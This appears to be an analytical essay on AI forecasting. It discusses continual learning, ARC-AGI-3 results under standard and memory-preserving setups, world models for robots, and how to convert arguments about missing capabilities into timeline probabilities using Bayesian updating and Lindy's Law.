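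Cursor's deployed autocomplete model is constantly retrained and does learn lastingly from its work, but it does only one narrow job. The leading general agents keep notes about their users without updating their weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interviewer suggested that remembering users might count as continual learning, and Sutton replied, "Their weights never change." He expects people will eventually copy an experienced agent and let each copy go on learning. Apart from forgetting, developers have a practical reason to hesitate, because their safety tests no longer apply to the model customers are using if its weights change after release.

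### The same model at 70% and at 100%

OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the setup also deleted the oldest part.

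OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without special settings for each company keeps the comparison fair. From September, ARC Prize published results for both setups.

| Model (2026) | Games | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
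|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | Semi-private | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

The semi-private games are harder than the public ones, and developers cannot see them in advance. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and those for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

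The adapted setup only let the models keep more of their own history. It gave them no hints about the games and no special tools. If a woman's memory were wiped after every move of a puzzle, leaving her only her notes, she would do badly, but that wouldn't show that she can't solve puzzles. For the same reason, the 100% score is the better measure of how well GPT-6.2 Astra plays these games.

The 70.3% is still a useful measure of how well the model chooses what to write down. That choice will matter in any job that runs longer than the memory system can handle. ARC Prize thinks a future general AI should also be able to solve the games under the standard conditions.

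Memory seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning effort set to "none" in the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points above its best score in the standard setup. It should have had little private reasoning to keep at that setting, so preserving the game history probably helped too.

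Although a forgetful setup held back a strong model, memory cannot explain most of the progress since July. The same two settings got GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3% on the easier games. About five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones. Standard scores also rose steeply.

GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they won. This is an impressive result by Chollet's standard of learning from little experience, at least if one counts only experience of the game itself. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses.

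It is hard to judge how unfamiliar the games were. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warned that developers can generate huge numbers of puzzles that resemble a test and train models on them. It reported a sign that Google's Gemini 3 had already seen ARC's older puzzles: the model used their code for colours although the prompt never mentioned it. Keeping the games secret prevents a model from memorizing solutions, but developers can still train it on similar games.

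The same paper argued in March that AI reasoning works only in fields the model already knows well. The later scores refute this if the games were new to the models. If developers had trained the models on thousands of similar games, the claim could still be true, but the limitation would matter less in practice, because developers could generate experience of a whole field when needed. A test in a very different format would help settle the question. ARC Prize calls the games closed-ended and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is a general AI.

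### Giving the model a body

To connect a language model to a robot, developers usually take a model trained on text and images and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The model then produces movements in response to camera images and an instruction such as "put the plates in the sink". In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot running one such model, π0.5, tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The company said the robot still made many mistakes.

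LeCun's approach adds a world model such as V-JEPA 2, which let a robot move unfamiliar objects. But Randall Balestriero, who has worked with LeCun on such models, says the biggest problem is knowing whether the model's abstract picture of a scene captures the information needed for planning. The Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, which quotes Balestriero, adds that V-JEPA 2 has not been clearly shown to support real planning in open environments.

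Robots handle unfamiliar objects and rooms more easily than unfamiliar tasks. A robot that can put any plate in any sink may still be unable to unblock the drain. General agency requires handling new tasks too, but the published successes are mostly with new objects and rooms.

Wang Xingxing, who founded the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said at the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that weak generalization is the biggest bottleneck for AI in robots. His view deserves some weight because he sells robots and has good reason to play up what they can do. LeCun said at Davos in January that he could not imagine building real agents without a world model. He may well be right, but he has a stake in the claim because his company is developing world models.

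Danijar Hafner, who led work on DeepMind's Dreamer 4, is more optimistic. Dreamer 4 learned a model of the game Minecraft from recorded play and then practised within that model. It collected diamonds, which takes thousands of actions in a newly generated world. Hafner therefore thinks the method for robots exists and now needs only data, computing power and work on the details. Minecraft is much easier to act in than a kitchen, however, because its blocks have simple physics and nothing slips out of a player's hand. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that whenever AI does something badly, people say a world model will fix it.

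Some products that companies call world models may not help a robot much. Transformer quotes World Labs, which makes world models, as saying that video generators of this type show "what a viewer would see, not what is". For example, a plate in a generated video can look right and still fall through the table.

Robots may also be behind because they have less to learn from. The internet supplied trillions of words but little first-person video of housework, so start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. If robots get steadily better at unfamiliar tasks as these recordings accumulate, the missing ingredient was mostly data. LeCun's case for a different design will be much stronger if they stop improving despite the added recordings.

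### Who was right when an addition works

Critics often claim that general agency requires some component that language models cannot have. When developers successfully add that component, they support the claim that agency requires it but disprove the claim that language models cannot have it.

The support is strongest when removing the part also removes the ability. The two ARC-AGI-3 setups come close to an add-it-back test, since they used the same weights and differed mainly in memory. Their results support critics who said that an agent needs a usable record of its own experience. They also show that it was wrong to infer from the scores of early 2026 that language models would be unable to explore or discover goals. Some models that scored badly that summer could already do much more. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 0.4% officially but 41.2% on the public games with PRO-LONG.

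The case of symbols is more mixed. Marcus argued in 2025 that the success of OpenAI's o3 with a Python interpreter had vindicated neurosymbolic AI. This is partly right, because models do better at many tasks when they can run code. But the models learned to write the symbols through ordinary training, and nobody had to build a library of rules first. A critic who expected the lack of symbols to stop language models would have been wrong. Outside tools are also not strictly necessary for planning, since Gemini 3.1 Pro rivalled the best conventional planner without them.

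Experiments could settle Sutton's claims that an agent needs weights that keep changing and that his cure for forgetting requires a new network. If a developer found another way for an existing transformer to build up lasting skills from its work, Sutton would be right about the need for changing weights but wrong to start from scratch. If an agent with frozen weights and a good log became an excellent video editor over six months, he would also be wrong about the need for changing weights, at least for that job.

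A critic can also say that a system with enough additions is no longer a language model. But what counts as part of the model changes over time. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, chain of thought began as a procedure that outside researchers wrapped around GPT-3, and OpenAI then developed it internally and built it into o1, a model released in 2024. The paper predicts that the best ideas from today's scaffolds will also be built into models. Someone who said in 2022 that language models would never reason without intermediate steps could count o1 as a success for that theory, but if they had used it to predict that language models would stay bad at mathematics, they would have been wrong within about two years.

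The fairest way to settle such disputes is to agree beforehand on which changes extend an existing system and which make it a new kind of system. LeCun, for example, claimed only that scaling language models would not be enough, so he can fairly say he was right if a robot learns to clean any house using a language model and a separate JEPA world model. He will have been wrong about what robots need if a robot does it using a language model trained on more recordings, with no separate world model.

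## What the surviving arguments are worth in a forecast

If robots need a separate world model, the delay depends on how soon somebody builds a good one. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both the chance that a missing-ingredient argument is right and the chance that developers will supply the ingredient in time.

### Turning an argument into a probability

Pick a capability and a date, such as an AI agent that can run a small online shop for a year without help by the end of 2032. Let q be the chance of getting there by then if nothing essential is missing. This is less than 1 because progress could slow for other reasons, such as a shortage of money or electricity. Let h be the chance that the capability requires an ingredient that current systems lack, and s the chance that developers supply it in time if so. Then

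forecast = q × [(1 − h) + h × s]

With illustrative values of q = 0.6, h = 0.5 and s = 0.4, the forecast is 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.42, so taking the argument seriously lowers the forecast from 60% to 42%. Someone certain that the ingredient is missing (h = 1) would still forecast 24%. To get close to zero, a critic also needs a very low s, but critics usually say much more about h.

The value of h depends on the capability. An argument about bodies might justify a high h for a robot plumber and an h near zero for an agent that writes software. A purely constitutive argument gives no reason to raise h for any capability.

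### Updating on a test

Suppose there is a test that models would have a 10% chance of passing if the ingredient is missing and a 70% chance of passing if it isn't. With h at 0.5, the overall chance of a pass is 0.4. If the models pass, Bayes' rule gives

new h = (0.5 × 0.1) / 0.4 = 0.125

and the forecast rises to about 0.56. If they fail, h rises to 0.75 and the forecast falls to 0.33.

These two forecasts, weighted by the chances of a pass and a failure, average 0.42, the same as before the test. A forecaster who already knows which way the next result will move the forecast should therefore move it now. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how well-known forecasters changed their dates. During 2025, several moved their dates later, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The post's author also admits to feeling that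 they know which way their next update will go, which is a sign of having updated too little.

A pass means less if developers could train their models on similar tasks, such as games like those in ARC-AGI-3. If such training gave models without the ingredient a 50% chance of passing, a pass would lower h only to 0.42 and raise the forecast to 0.45. An add-it-back test can change s as well as h, because a success suggests both that the ingredient matters and that developers can supply it.

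Some arguments have no bearing on whether models will pass the test. If models would have a 70% chance of passing whether or not the ingredient is missing, h stays at 0.5 whatever the result. Passes don't weaken such an argument, but failures don't support it either, so a critic who dismisses every pass as irrelevant should not cite the failures as evidence.

### What experts think is missing

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. According to van der Weij, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve artificial general intelligence.

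That question is only about scaling, so we can't tell from the answers what the respondents thought about s or about any date. The answers also predate the models of 2026.

The report came from a panel of 24 experienced researchers. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the weaknesses they saw in AI systems, including long-term planning, continual learning, memory for past events and causal reasoning. Planning has improved a great deal since then, at least on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

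According to Ojha's *The Man Who Can't Be Moved*, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, later said that researchers mostly agree general AI will need breakthroughs beyond the current approach, and that these are likely to come within 5 to 20 years. This is one person's impression, not a survey, but it shows that a high h is compatible with a fairly high s.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has given figures for both h and the whole forecast. His roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing, which Transformer reported in 2026, amount to an h of about 0.5. In January he also gave a 50% chance of general AI within the decade, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. If both figures refer to the same capability and date, then

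q × (0.5 + 0.5s) = 0.5

A q of 0.7 would then correspond to an s of about 0.43. If Hassabis thought the missing ideas had almost no chance of being found in time, he would have to be nearly certain of success if none were missing. The calculation is rough because he made the two statements on different occasions. His definition of general AI is also demanding, since it includes every human cognitive ability, up to the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists.

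### The shortened forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company has when it would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. The group takes this to mean that it could automate all white-collar work.

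In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

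Their main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They have several ideas about why the model was wrong but no firm conclusion.

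They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| What they extrapolated | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Their earlier model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

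In the spring, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had already raised its author's estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, did not go as far as the AI Futures Project and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

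Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. People who expect a long wait often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think that obstacles such as the difficulty of collecting data will slow progress in other fields. They would expect much the same acceleration at Anthropic as anyone else would, so seeing it should not change their h for other kinds of work.

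The acceleration could still change s. If AI makes AI research much faster, researchers are more likely to find a missing ingredient by any given date. Faster research helps less if the ingredient is data that takes years to collect, such as the results of business decisions.

Tadepalli also questions how much of the acceleration came from AI. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. By Tadepalli's calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up only 40% of the team's staff to use current models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same calculation, that implies a speed-up of about 1.3-fold, not counting whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Tadepalli thinks extra computing power for experiments may explain about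 as much of the acceleration as AI's help does.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI handles inside companies with the length expected from METR's time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the expected length was 33 times what OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times what Google measured. If ordinary work is that much harder for AI than benchmark tasks, forecasts based on benchmarks need a lower q, a higher h or both.

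The recent record is a reason not to dismiss forecasts of short timelines, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Skilled forecasters of world events underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. But we can't tell from 18 months of fast progress whether a barrier lies further ahead.

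### A careful forecast of a long wait

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, one of the more careful arguments for a long wait, Ege Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, meaning work that people can do from a computer at home. He expected agents to run into Moravec's paradox, the observation that many abilities people find easy are hard for machines. He also doubted that AI could set off runaway progress by improving software alone.

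The evidence since Erdil made his forecast in April 2025 mostly points towards an earlier date than he predicted. Agents have become far more successful on the Remote Labor Index, and if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is also speeding up AI research considerably. Neither result refutes him, because the index leaves out jobs that involve talking to clients or working in a team, where Moravec's paradox might matter most, and a 1.7-fold speed-up is not runaway progress.

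### Why needing an insight widens a forecast

Some critics are confident that something is missing but don't predict when it will be found. *A Bear Case*, an essay from 2025, predicts that no known way of improving AI will lead to general AI, but adds, "I don't know the timings". This combination is reasonable because it is hard to predict when an insight will come, as the 2014 review of AI predictions pointed out.

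The blog post Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb for when one has almost no other information. If nobody knows how far we are through the gap between two big advances, the rest of the gap is as likely to be longer than the part already past as shorter. When t years have passed since the last advance, the chance that the next one comes within w years is

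s = w / (t + w)

The transformer appeared nine years ago. If general AI needs another advance that big, the chance that the advance comes within three years is 3/12, or 25%. The chance rises to 40% within six years, 50% within nine and 75% within 27. The earlier example used an s of 0.4, which is what this rule gives for six years.

Engineers who expect a bridge to take nine years might be wrong by two or three years in either direction. If people expect an insight to take nine years, there is a one in four chance that it takes less than three years and a one in four chance that it takes more than 27.

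The effect is clearer when nobody knows whether an insight is needed. Suppose h is 0.5 and the wait follows Lindy's Law. Then there is a 50% chance of no delay, a 25% chance of a delay of more than nine years, and a 10% chance of a delay of more than 36 years. The argument hardly changes the early dates but adds a long tail of late ones, so anyone preparing for AI has to plan for both.

Lindy's Law is a crude guide, and its estimate depends on how big an advance one thinks is needed. The median wait is 16 years for an advance as big as deep learning, but only two years for one as big as chain of thought, which Astral Codex Ten also counts as a landmark and dates to 2024. The next big advance might also not be the one general AI needs. But AI has far more researchers than it used to, and AI itself now helps them, so Astral Codex Ten expects a shorter wait than the rule gives.

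A new insight could also take effect quickly. Astral Codex Ten argues that developers spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and that they now have the computers. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes argues that general AI requires a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has found yet, and he takes the human brain as proof that something of the kind is possible. He expects systems built on it to need remarkably little computation to train. If he is right, developers could have very little time to prepare between the discovery and its effects.

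Dwarkesh Patel's prediction of superintelligence by 2030 shows how much a forecast can depend on s. Less than a year earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected "actual AGI" in the next decade or two. Suppose someone with q = 0.6 and h = 0.9 comes to think, as Patel has, that AI may find a better way of learning, and so raises s from 0.2 to 0.7. Their forecast rises from 17% to 44%, although they are still just as sure that something is missing.

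### Several arguments at once

In the first example, the argument multiplied the forecast by 0.7. Suppose a forecaster finds five such arguments equally persuasive, about planning, memory, continual learning, causal reasoning and learning from few examples. Multiplying by 0.7 for each one would cut the forecast from 60% to 10%.

That would be right only if the five arguments were independent, and they probably aren't. If an agent forgets what a client asked for three months ago and repeats an old mistake, critics could cite this one failure as evidence of poor planning, poor memory and a lack of continual learning. One discovery might also fix several problems at once. An agent that retained what it learned from its work would remember more and might also learn to predict the effects of its actions. At Davos, Hassabis listed few-shot learning, continual learning, long-term memory, and reasoning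 and planning as gaps, yet he thought perhaps one or two breakthroughs would be enough.

If all five arguments described the same missing ingredient, the forecast would be 42%, as with a single argument. The right figure is probably between 10% and 42%. To estimate it, a forecaster can take the missing ingredients one at a time and ask how likely each is to block progress if developers have already supplied the others. If solving continual learning would probably solve the rest, the other four arguments might multiply the forecast by 0.9 in total, instead of by 0.7 each, which gives 38%.

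Forecasts of fast progress can have the same problem. The AI Futures Project's methods all give dates in 2027 or 2028, but several of them rely on evidence from Anthropic. If Tadepalli is right that extra computing power explains much of the acceleration there, several of those dates would move later together.
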